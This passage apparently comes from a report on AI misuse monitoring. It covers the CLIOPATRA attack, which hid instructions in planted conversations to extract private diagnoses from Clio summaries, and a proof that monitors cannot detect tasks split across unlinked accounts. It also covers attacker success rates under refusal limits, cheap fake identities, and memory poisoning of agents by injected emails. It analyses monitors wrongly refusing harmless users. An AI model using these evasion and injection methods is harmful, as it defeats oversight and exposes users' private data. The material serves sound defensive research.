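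Anthropic has used a related system, Clio, since 2024 to study how people use Claude. Clio uses a model to describe each conversation without personal details, groups similar descriptions, discards small groups and summarizes the rest. Another model then checks whether each summary protects privacy. Like monitors that compare accounts, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, but it wasn't designed to block requests as they arrive. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system recovered the topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data.

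Unlike that audit, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested deliberate attempts to extract the data, using the researchers' own copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. Their imagined attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker added conversations that Clio was likely to group with the patient's, and hid instructions in them for the models that wrote the summaries.

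In the most widely quoted result, the attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of conversations with almost no errors, but this was on a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models. The comparable figure was 17% with Claude models, which Anthropic's Clio uses. An attacker who guessed in every case was right 39% of the time with Claude, compared with 22% for someone who never saw Clio's summaries.

The attack became much less effective in larger datasets, where the attacker's conversations were less likely to be grouped with the patient's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases extracted fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio normally processes far more chats than that. But the answers the attacker did get were correct at every dataset size, so uncertainty would not protect the few people affected.

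In this test, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries, across four model families, from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them its top rating. The check looked for names and addresses, and treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect the output, worked better. At a fairly weak setting, it reduced the attacker's precision with Claude models from 100% to 48%, but the noise also makes the summaries less useful.

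Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions used the system for their own studies. Testers who audited the pilot's privacy couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who deliberately insert conversations, and that publishing summaries gives such people a motive and a way to see the results.

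A misuse monitor reveals less to an outsider because it returns a refusal instead of a summary. But its judge still reads text written by attackers, and red-teamers got past it in 116 of the 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead it. Refusals can also leak information in principle. TwinGate refuses some requests because someone else sent a related one earlier, so an attacker could send a carefully chosen question to find out whether anyone had asked something similar.

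### How long companies keep the evidence

A monitor can't connect today's request with one the provider has deleted. Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't keep their prompts or Claude's replies. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

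Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies storing conversations by citing attacks that become visible only over many requests, such as state-sponsored espionage or sending hundreds of variations of a prompt. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

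Every monitor in this section depends on stored history, which is a strong reason to keep some. There is less support for keeping 30 days in particular, because none of these experiments tested how recall changes with the number of days stored. An attacker could also wait until the records are deleted before continuing, although such delays would make an attack that needs thousands of requests impractical. Each extra day of storage also increases the amount of data that a thief, a court or a dishonest employee could obtain.

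Many businesses objected to the rule, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their clients' information. In August, OpenAI offered them an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't read the conversation. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for review and reporting.

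In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can also leave conversations in the customer's own cloud. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, any flags go to the customer's staff. The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under that rule, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added in November. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

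Both systems limit what the provider's employees can see, but software still has to read the conversations. It is unclear whether either system can compare conversations that belong to different customers. If each customer's data stays separate, an attacker who uses accounts at several companies would again leave only a fragment of the attack in each company's data.

Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the culprit is a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. But if the customer is the attacker, as with the shell company that Anthropic says MiniMax used, the flag warns the attacker. Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers who receive their own flags, and the large regulated firms that helped design the system are unlikely to be fronts. A provider that extends such privacy to smaller or newer customers would have to be more certain who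 they are.

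## A proof of what monitors cannot infer from unlinked accounts

Monitors that compare accounts look for requests that resemble each other or serve a common purpose. But a split task does harm only when the attacker combines the answers, which happens on the attacker's own computer. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TwinGate, published *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They proved that no monitor can detect this step from the requests alone, and they calculated how many harmless requests a service must refuse if it tries to stop such attacks anyway.

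The idea that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one predates this proof. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued that making a model resist jailbreaks is not enough, because an attacker can extract dangerous knowledge through a series of separate questions. Sun and colleagues added the question of who receives the answers.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a forbidden program has three parts, and accounts A, B and C each ask a service for a different part. Harmless programmers also want each of these parts. One person might control all three accounts and assemble the program, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each use their part in their own project. In either case, the service receives the same text from the same accounts in the same order.

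Any rule the service follows must treat the two worlds alike. When A's request arrives, the service has the same information in both worlds, so the rule produces the same decision. When B's request arrives, the history is still identical, including the decision about A, and the same holds for C. If the rule is randomized, each decision has the same probability in both worlds. Allowing all three requests therefore lets an attack succeed in the first world and does no harm in the second. Refusing one of them stops an attacker in the first world but wrongs a stranger in the second, and the service can't find out which it has done.

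A better model would not solve this, because Sun and colleagues already gave the defender in their proof a complete history, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which part each request supplies. They also proved that nothing computed from the record can help, including embeddings, suspicion scores, draft answers and the model's internal activations, because the results would be the same in both worlds. For the same reason, a provider can't work out from its own logs how many attacks of this kind have succeeded.

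### How many harmless requests a defense must refuse

A service that can't identify the attacker can still refuse some parts to everyone. Sun and colleagues worked out the lowest attack success rate it could achieve in this way, under four main assumptions:

- The attacker needs every part of a task, can't get any of them elsewhere, and asks for each part once.
- Harmless users ask for the same parts, and nothing the service can see makes any of the matching requests more likely than the others to be the attacker's.
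- Each harmless request matches only one part of one task.
- The service knows which part of each task the fewest harmless users want.

The lowest possible attack success rate is then

1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. Here B is the number of matching harmless requests that the service expects to refuse during one attack campaign. To find D, take the part of each task that harmless users request least often, count those requests, and add up the counts for all the tasks.

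For example, suppose there are two forbidden tasks. Harmless users send 5, 20 and 50 requests for the three parts of one task, and 3 and 10 requests for the two parts of the other. D is then 5 + 3 = 8. To stop both tasks every time, the service must refuse all eight of these harmless requests. If it refuses at most two on average, attackers will succeed at least 75% of the time.

The service needs to withhold only one part of each task, so it chooses the part that affects the fewest harmless users. But it can't distinguish the attacker's request from theirs, so if it refuses the attacker with a probability of 25%, it must refuse each of those users with the same probability. Its best policy is to make one random choice for the whole campaign, refusing the chosen parts of both tasks with a probability of 25%. If it chose separately for each task, an attacker who needed only one of them would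 succeed 94% of the time instead of 75%.

A service can therefore stop a harmful task with few wrongful refusals when harmless users rarely want one of the task's necessary parts. In Sun and colleagues' data, a service could stop the quarter of the tasks that require the fewest such refusals by refusing 2.2% of the matching harmless requests. Stopping all the tasks would require refusing 17.5%. If harmless traffic grows evenly, these percentages stay the same, but the number of wrongful refusals rises.

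### Retries and recognizable customers

If the attacker can try each part up to R times, the lowest possible success rate becomes

1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]).

Here β is the share of matching harmless requests that the service refuses, including retries by harmless users it has already refused. d is the equivalent of D as a share. It is the sum, over all tasks, of the share of harmless requests, not counting retries, that ask for the task's least requested part. In the simplest version of the data, 91 tasks have 365 parts between them and each part gets one harmless request, so d is 91/365, or 24.9%.

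If the service refuses 1% of the matching harmless requests, an attacker with one attempt per part succeeds at least 96% of the time (1 − 0.01/0.249 ≈ 0.96). With five attempts per part, the quantity in square brackets is 5 − 4 × 0.01 = 4.96, and the minimum rises to 99.2%.

The extra attempts help the attacker because the service must refuse all five to withhold a part, and it also refuses harmless users who retry. The result depends on how the service counts these refusals. If a harmless user counts as denied only when every attempt fails, the attacker's minimum success rate is 1 − f/d, where f is the share of harmless users' jobs that the service blocks completely. This minimum does not depend on the number of attempts, and at f = 1% it is still 96%.

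These figures assume that harmless users' accounts look as unfamiliar as the attacker's. If harmless users are recognizable, the service can stop attacks while refusing far fewer harmless requests. Suppose the harmless requests for each part all come from one established customer, while the attacker uses new accounts. For one part of each task, the service can refuse the first request from any account it hasn't seen before and allow later ones. In the full data, with 11,393 harmless requests, this rule would refuse 91 of them, one per task, or 0.8%. It would also stop every attack that gets only one attempt. If every harmless request came from a new account, the rule would refuse 1,998 of them, or 17.5%.

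The rule does little harm to customers because someone who has been refused once can come back and be accepted. An attacker can come back too, so the service has to refuse newcomers several times in a row, and wrongful refusals soon exceed an acceptable level. The table shows the lowest attack success rate possible if the service refuses no more than 1% of matching harmless requests.

| Attempts allowed per part | Harmless users recognizable | Harmless users not recognizable |
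|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 92.1% | 99.7% |

The middle column uses the full data, and the right-hand column uses the simplest version. Both approach 100% as the number of attempts grows, so unlimited retries remove nearly all the benefit of recognizable customers. The service could avoid this only by refusing some necessary part every time, which would always shut out harmless newcomers who want that part. The attacker learns from a refusal that the attempt failed, but the service can't learn from its mistakes because it doesn't know whether it refused an attacker or a harmless newcomer.

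Real services probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random ways of grouping the harmless requests. At the same 1% limit, a rule that refused newcomers left the attacker with a median success rate of 80% with one attempt and 98.75% with 16. For 90% of the groupings, the one-attempt rate was between 36% and 91%. The result depends heavily on how harmless requests are distributed across accounts, and they had no data on this from a real provider.

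### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested whether working monitors came close to these limits. They began with 491 small programming tasks that had an unauthorized purpose and that two commercial models refused outright. An open model with its refusals removed played the attacker. A task qualified only if the attacker failed at it alone but succeeded after splitting it into parts and getting each part from a commercial service. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matching harmless requests for every part.

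Sun and colleagues repeatedly changed which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, without changing anything a monitor could see. They did this so that monitors couldn't succeed just by recognizing the attacker's wording.

They compared ten policies. One had no defense, and eight were monitors, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor. The tenth had an unrealistic advantage because it had exact information about which part each request supplied. An acceptable policy could refuse at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

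In the main test, no policy that stayed within both caps stopped more than a few percent of the attacks. Against the best of these policies, attackers succeeded 97.6% of the time with one attempt. Three other policies lowered that rate to about 94%, but each exceeded the 1% cap. On unfamiliar kinds of task with many matching harmless requests, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt, and every time with two, against every policy within both caps.

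When there was only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, two monitors did better, limiting attackers to success rates of 40% and 65% on one attempt. With five attempts, these rates rose to 84% and 100%.

The policy with exact knowledge provides the clearest evidence, because its failures can't come from misreading a request. With one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the matching harmless requests, because it combined requests from strangers. With a separate record for each account, as Magnet keeps, it refused no harmless requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each part of the attack.

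The eight monitors are weaker evidence. To save computing, four of them used a small model as the judge and showed it only a 400-character excerpt of each request. The typical request was more than 6,000 characters long, and the harmless ones opened with a block of background text, so for nearly all the harmless requests in the main test, the excerpt left out the part that asked for code.

Sun and colleagues later removed the background text and scored the requests again. Most of the scores could still separate these requests from unrelated traffic, but none could reliably separate the attacker's original requests from the harmless ones. Their version of Brown and colleagues' monitor gave almost every request the same score, so the test is weak evidence of how well the original monitor would work. A better monitor might get closer to the theoretical limit, but it couldn't exceed that limit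 while the assumptions hold.

The limit also looks less discouraging if a provider counts its mistakes as a share of all harmless requests. In one simulation, only about 1 in 1,600 harmless requests were matching requests. The policy with exact knowledge could have stopped every attack by refusing a quarter of these matching requests, or 0.016% of all harmless requests. That is less than the 0.05% of live requests that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused.

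Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting understates the defense's burden on users, because the refusals all fall on people who need the same few things. The simulation also covered only 23 tasks, and a longer list of forbidden tasks would match more ordinary requests. Still, a provider might reasonably accept such a burden to prevent a few catastrophic tasks, if it could recognize their parts accurately.

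### Where the proof applies

The proof covers split tasks whose parts harmless users also request. It doesn't show that someone can repeat a recognizable jailbreak from many accounts without being noticed, because a jailbreak often contains wording that harmless users have no reason to send. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor caught people who reused variants under new user IDs, a case outside the proof's assumptions. The proof also doesn't cover tasks with a part that only attackers want, and the service can refuse that part without harming anyone.

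The proof also assumes that the service cannot link the attacker's accounts. Real attackers often leave links between their accounts, such as the shared payment methods in the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product roadmap.

But those campaigns involved hundreds or thousands of accounts and at least 150,000 exchanges each. Someone who needs three answers from three accounts leaves far fewer traces. Anthropic can also only report networks whose accounts it has linked, so these cases don't show how often attackers' accounts remain unlinked.

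### Who pays when identities are free

Economists had studied a similar problem in online communities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) modeled a large population of players who meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players can look up everything that has happened under a name.

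If names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by punishing a cheater in the next round. If names are free, the cheater takes a new one and looks like a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat them in their first round, which makes starting over unattractive. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff falls from nearly 1 to about

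1 − α/(2 − α).

With a turnover of 10%, it is about 0.95. The loss falls on honest newcomers, who have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does substantially better than one in which players distrust newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would be little fairer, because in a large population somebody nearly always has, if only by accident.

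A rule that refuses the first request from every new account imposes dues of this kind. But dues work less well on attackers than on Friedman and Resnick's players, who want to keep a good reputation because they will need it again. Someone who needs a dangerous answer only once doesn't have that reason. Players can also see who cheated, whereas when an attacker splits a task across requests, every request looks like cooperation. Even a permanent identity therefore won't acquire a bad reputation unless the service records which parts of the task it has supplied.

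In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined networks in which no central authority vouches for anyone's identity. In such a network, a participant can check that two identities are distinct only by demanding something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

Douceur proved that such checks offer only limited protection. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. If the puzzles don't arrive simultaneously, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Asking accepted participants to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because enough fake participants can vouch for more fakes.

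An AI company is in a better position because it issues the accounts and can demand documents. However, a company that only asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to distinguish one person from another. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, fake verification by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025.

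At those prices, the 20 replacement accounts in the earlier ban example would cost about $5 or $100. The figures cover online platforms in general, and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

### Linking people without naming them

Sun and colleagues suggest several ways around this limit, which either give the service new information or restrict what an attacker can do with the answers. The most direct is to link accounts reliably. A service that knows A, B and C are the same person can put their requests in one record and withhold the last part.

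This doesn't have to reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which a trusted intermediary would issue once per person for each online community. They compared the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the identifier inside, which the intermediary never sees.

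In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) developed a similar idea. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, which lets them prove they are a real person without disclosing anything else. Each service sees a different pseudonym for that person. A service can therefore limit everyone to one account and keep out people it has banned, but different services can't connect their records.

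An attacker can therefore still divide a task among companies, and a service that accepts credentials from five issuers may have to tolerate up to five accounts per person.

Even if the service could identify every user perfectly, the proof would still apply if A, B and C were three real people secretly working together, because the service's record would be the same as for three strangers. Linking accounts forces an attacker to find accomplices or borrow identities, which is a serious obstacle for someone acting alone but a minor one for an organization with staff.

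### Charging for new identities and limiting attempts

Making new identities expensive works best against attackers who need many of them. If each account costs $500, as assumed earlier, an attacker who completes a four-part task on the first attempt would spend at most $2,000 on four accounts, a fifth of the cost of replacing banned accounts in that example.

Fees also affect people unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given sum matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy keeps out the poor. An AI service's fee could exclude students while barely deterring a state-sponsored group.

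Limiting the number of attempts has a similar weakness. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit each user's requests without revealing which requests belong together. A user registers once, after an identity check, and receives a credential. For each request, a protected area of the service's processor, which even the service can't look into, turns the credential, the time period and a counter into a one-time token. The counter has a maximum and the service refuses reused tokens, so nobody can exceed the limit. The method handles about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core, which is fast enough for a large service.

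STAR limits retries but doesn't help the service link requests from the same user. The service can verify only that no user has exceeded the limit, so it can't detect that one person has asked for all the parts of a task. It also can't distinguish requests by established harmless customers from anyone else's. In the earlier table, that moves the service from the middle column to the right-hand one, where cutting attackers from five attempts to one lowers their success only from 99.2% to 96%. A limit tied to recognizable accounts could be far more effective, but it would weaken the privacy that STAR is meant to protect.

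### Controlling how answers are used

A provider can also try to prevent anyone from combining the answers. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, sandboxes (closed environments where code can run without reaching other systems), permissions limited to particular jobs, and controlled release of the output. For example, a provider could let an agent test a client's network only after the client had confirmed permission, and keep the resulting code inside the provider's own environment. If a user tried to assemble a forbidden program there, the provider would see the assembly, which is missing from its record of requests.

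This remedy suits agents that work on the provider's machines. It does little for chat, where users can keep a copy of every answer. It also burdens harmless programmers, who usually want to run the code somewhere else.

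## OpenAI's safety summaries: giving the model notes on earlier conversations

The model that writes the reply usually doesn't see the evidence that monitors and account records collect. On May 14, 2026, OpenAI announced a system that gives the model some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on a user's earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in a later one. OpenAI built them for people who may be about to hurt themselves or someone else, not to stop jailbreaks. They still address the same weakness, because they let ChatGPT start a new conversation with some information about earlier ones.

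### How a note changes a reply

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to the notes, for example by calming the conversation or withholding harmful details. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

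Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has felt hopeless since losing her job and that her family would be better off without her. Three days later, she opens a new conversation and asks how to find a good home for her dog by the weekend. On its own, this is an ordinary question, and a list of local shelters would be a good answer. But giving away a pet can be a sign that someone is considering suicide, and the earlier conversation makes that more likely.

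If ChatGPT has a note about the earlier conversation, it can help with the dog, ask how she has been and whether she is safe, and offer a crisis line. If she had asked for something she could use to hurt herself, it could refuse that part and respond to the rest.

The note doesn't make the worrying explanation the likely one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask this question is at acute risk, and that a message like her first one is 50 times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. Then

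odds with the note = odds without it × 50 = (1/999) × 50 ≈ 0.05,

which is a probability of about 4.8%. More than 95 in 100 such users would only need a home for their dog. A kind question costs them very little, while a ban or a call to the police would be a serious mistake. This is the best argument for giving the evidence to the model, which can adjust its reply to a 5% risk. Most of the monitors in earlier sections can only allow a request or refuse it.

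The same arithmetic supports a narrow scope. If only 1 in 100,000 people who asked a question were at risk, the same note would raise the probability to just 0.05%, and nearly all the extra caution would be misplaced. OpenAI gives a similar reason, describing these cases as uncommon and saying it wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

### Memory for safety and memory for personalization

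ChatGPT also has an ordinary memory, which serves a different purpose. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it uses past chats, saved details, files and connected apps to personalize replies. Users can read a summary of what it holds, correct mistakes, delete items or turn memory off.

Neither that page nor OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a way to read or correct the safety notes. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can use earlier context in rare, high-risk situations, including in temporary chats, which otherwise create no memories.

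| | Ordinary memory | Safety summaries | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the history | The model that replies | The model that replies | Monitoring software, and sometimes human reviewers |
| Purpose | Personal replies | Safer replies when the risk is serious | Blocking requests or acting against accounts |
| Can the user turn it off? | Yes | No | Usually not |

Letting users turn off the notes would defeat their purpose, since anyone who wanted to hide a plan could turn them off. OpenAI could still give users a right to see their notes. This would let them correct errors, but it would also show attackers what the system detects.

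An outside monitor doesn't pass its warnings to the model writing the reply. Private Safety Processing, for example, alerts OpenAI but not the model. Human review of flagged chats is also slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with millions of messages. A note can affect the next reply without waiting for a reviewer, but a mistake in the note can therefore reach the user before anyone has checked it.

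### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. Some tests used one long conversation, and others spread the warning signs over several. The results for the tests with several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI published the improvements but not the scores before and after, and it didn't say whether "improved by 52%" means a relative increase or a rise of 52 percentage points. Because a score can't exceed 100%, each reported improvement still limits how high the earlier score could have been.

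| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier score, if relative | Highest possible earlier score, if in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| One conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86.2% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 71.9% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 65.8% | 48% |

On either reading, the model had previously failed at least a third of the harm-to-others tests that spanned multiple conversations. The tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

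Without the starting scores, readers can't tell whether the largest percentage gain reflects the most progress. If the improvements are relative, a 52% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30.4%, which removes only 13% of the failures. A 16% gain could mean a rise from 80% to 92.8%, which removes 64% of them. OpenAI could have published the scores here, since it had listed scores for an older and a newer version side by side in an October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card.

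It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the notes, because OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs at the same time. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score on a separate set of hard conversations rose from 84.4% at launch to 87.5% with a May update and 93.7% with a June one. OpenAI normally runs that benchmark without its system-level safeguards, so this rise probably reflects changes to the model itself. Such changes may also explain some of the gain in the May tests.

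### When a note is wrong

OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The summarizing model was therefore better at choosing relevant information than at getting the facts right. This is a concern because errors matter more in notes about suicide or violence than in notes about everyday preferences.

An average of 4.34 could reflect many minor errors or fewer serious ones. It could mean that 67% of notes scored 5 and 33% scored 3, in which case a third of the notes might contain a minor slip. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that 83.5% scored 5 and 16.5% scored 1, in which case about one note in six would be badly wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the distribution or say whether people or models did the grading.

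A novelist might ask ChatGPT for help with a narrator who wants to die. If the note on that conversation leaves out that the narrator is fictional, it is relevant but false. When the novelist later asks about a medicine, ChatGPT may answer guardedly or keep suggesting a crisis line. In a single conversation, she could scroll up and point out the misunderstanding, but the note affects new conversations too, and she may never learn why the replies have changed.

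Shared accounts create another problem. If a couple uses one login, a note about one partner could affect replies to the other. A well-meant question about the despair one partner expressed last week could also reveal to the other something the first wanted to keep private.

Deleting the notes after a while limits such damage, but OpenAI hasn't published how long it keeps them. Its help pages give a 30-day limit for keeping temporary chats for safety purposes and for keeping logs of deleted memories, but they don't apply either limit to the notes. Keeping the notes for less time would clear mistakes sooner but also delete real warnings sooner.

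OpenAI checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse. Replies written with and without the notes were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This is reassuring about the average chat, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate. If a false note affected 1 in 1,000 users, a comparison of 10,000 everyday chats from different people would include only about ten of them, too few to change the overall preference. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so 1 in 1,000 would be more than a million people. A better test would count how often novelists, nurses and bereaved people receive unwarranted caution.

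### Why attackers are a harder case

OpenAI's May tests imitated people in distress, who may reveal it without meaning to and often aren't trying to defeat the system. Attackers choose words to avoid suspicion and change them after a refusal, so good results with people at risk don't show how well the system resists attackers. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published nine days earlier, reported separate tests of adaptive jailbreaks. They showed a decline from GPT-5.3 Instant, though OpenAI called that result directional.

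Decomposition would be especially hard to catch with notes, because the summarizing model has no warning sign to record if each conversation contains only a harmless-looking part of the task. Notes should work better against someone who openly asks for forbidden help, is refused, and tries again in a new conversation.

OpenAI has said that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, "with careful safeguards in place." False alarms in those fields could do more harm than an unnecessary question about someone's mood, because the resulting refusals could stop a toxicologist or penetration tester from working.

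By September, OpenAI was using account history in its cybersecurity defenses in another form. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its newest model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained this adjustable boundary into the model. Neither document mentions giving the model notes on what the user did. A risk level exposes less of someone's history than a note does, but it gives the model less to reason with. For example, a note that mentions a penetration test might help the model recognize legitimate work, while a "high risk" label would not.

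Either method could make retries less useful without closing the account. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each try, and a note or risk level cuts this to 0.1% after ten failures. Over 100 tries, the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 17%. But an attacker who opens a new account after every ten tries, using ten accounts in all, has a 63% chance again. OpenAI doesn't say whether notes carry over between linked accounts, and people can also use ChatGPT without signing in. A banned user who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, might also leave the notes behind.

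### Tests and changes since May

The Astra card also covers "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations. It is apparently the same system or its successor. OpenAI tested Astra on ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence, with and without this safeguard, and reported significant gains on every set. Testing the same prompts both ways is the right design for separating the effect of the notes from that of a better model.

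The closest independent evidence concerns a different system, the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a teenager's statements are.

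That is a small number of accounts, and the safety notes may work differently. But the finding illustrates a danger that any system relying on history may give too little weight to a clear warning on a new account. Stored evidence should add to the judgment of the current message, but the system should not require it before taking that message seriously. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted.

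In late October, OpenAI announced stronger measures against violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, so the measure depends on counting ended chats across sessions.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objects that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. In one case that OpenAI cited, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his son. Authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues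 that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The case shows how much can depend on an incomplete record. A safety note records far less of a conversation, but it usually leads only to a more careful reply.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, on how well its safeguards work. The report could include the false-alarm rate and retention period for the notes, but Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to particular measurements.

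## Poisoned memory in language-model agents

OpenAI's safety summaries let something said in one conversation change the replies in another. An agent with persistent memory is open to similar influence from anyone whose text it reads, such as the sender of an email. If the agent saves that text as a fact or a rule, later sessions may begin with the attacker's words in the context, in which case the agent's memory of the attack helps the attacker.

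### How an agent's memory works

At the start of a session, the service typically searches the memory store for entries related to the user's request and adds them to the model's context. The agent then does the task, reading files, emails or web pages as needed. When the session ends, the service saves something from it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write this cycle as two functions:

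cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the request in session t, cₜ is the text retrieved for it, τₜ is the record of the whole session, and Mₜ is the memory store after the session. The record includes what the agent read as well as what the user wrote, so a stranger's email can change the store. The store then determines what text the model receives later.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of long-term memory into facts (such as a user's preferences), records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures the agent can reuse. An agent may save something because a message tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems useful. It may also save a summary when a conversation gets too long, or turn a finished task into a procedure. Except when it follows an explicit command, the model decides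 what to keep, so false information can be saved just because it looks relevant.

The model may treat a saved entry as reliable for several reasons. It processes its whole context as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. Many systems also don't record where an entry came from, so a claim from a web page can later look like part of the agent's existing knowledge. Some services put memories in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which models are trained to treat as authoritative.

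### One email, many later tasks

Without memory, an attacker's text can influence an agent only while the text is in the context, so affecting ten sessions means reaching the agent ten times. If the agent saves the text to memory, one attack can affect all ten sessions, and banning the attacker's account doesn't remove the saved text.

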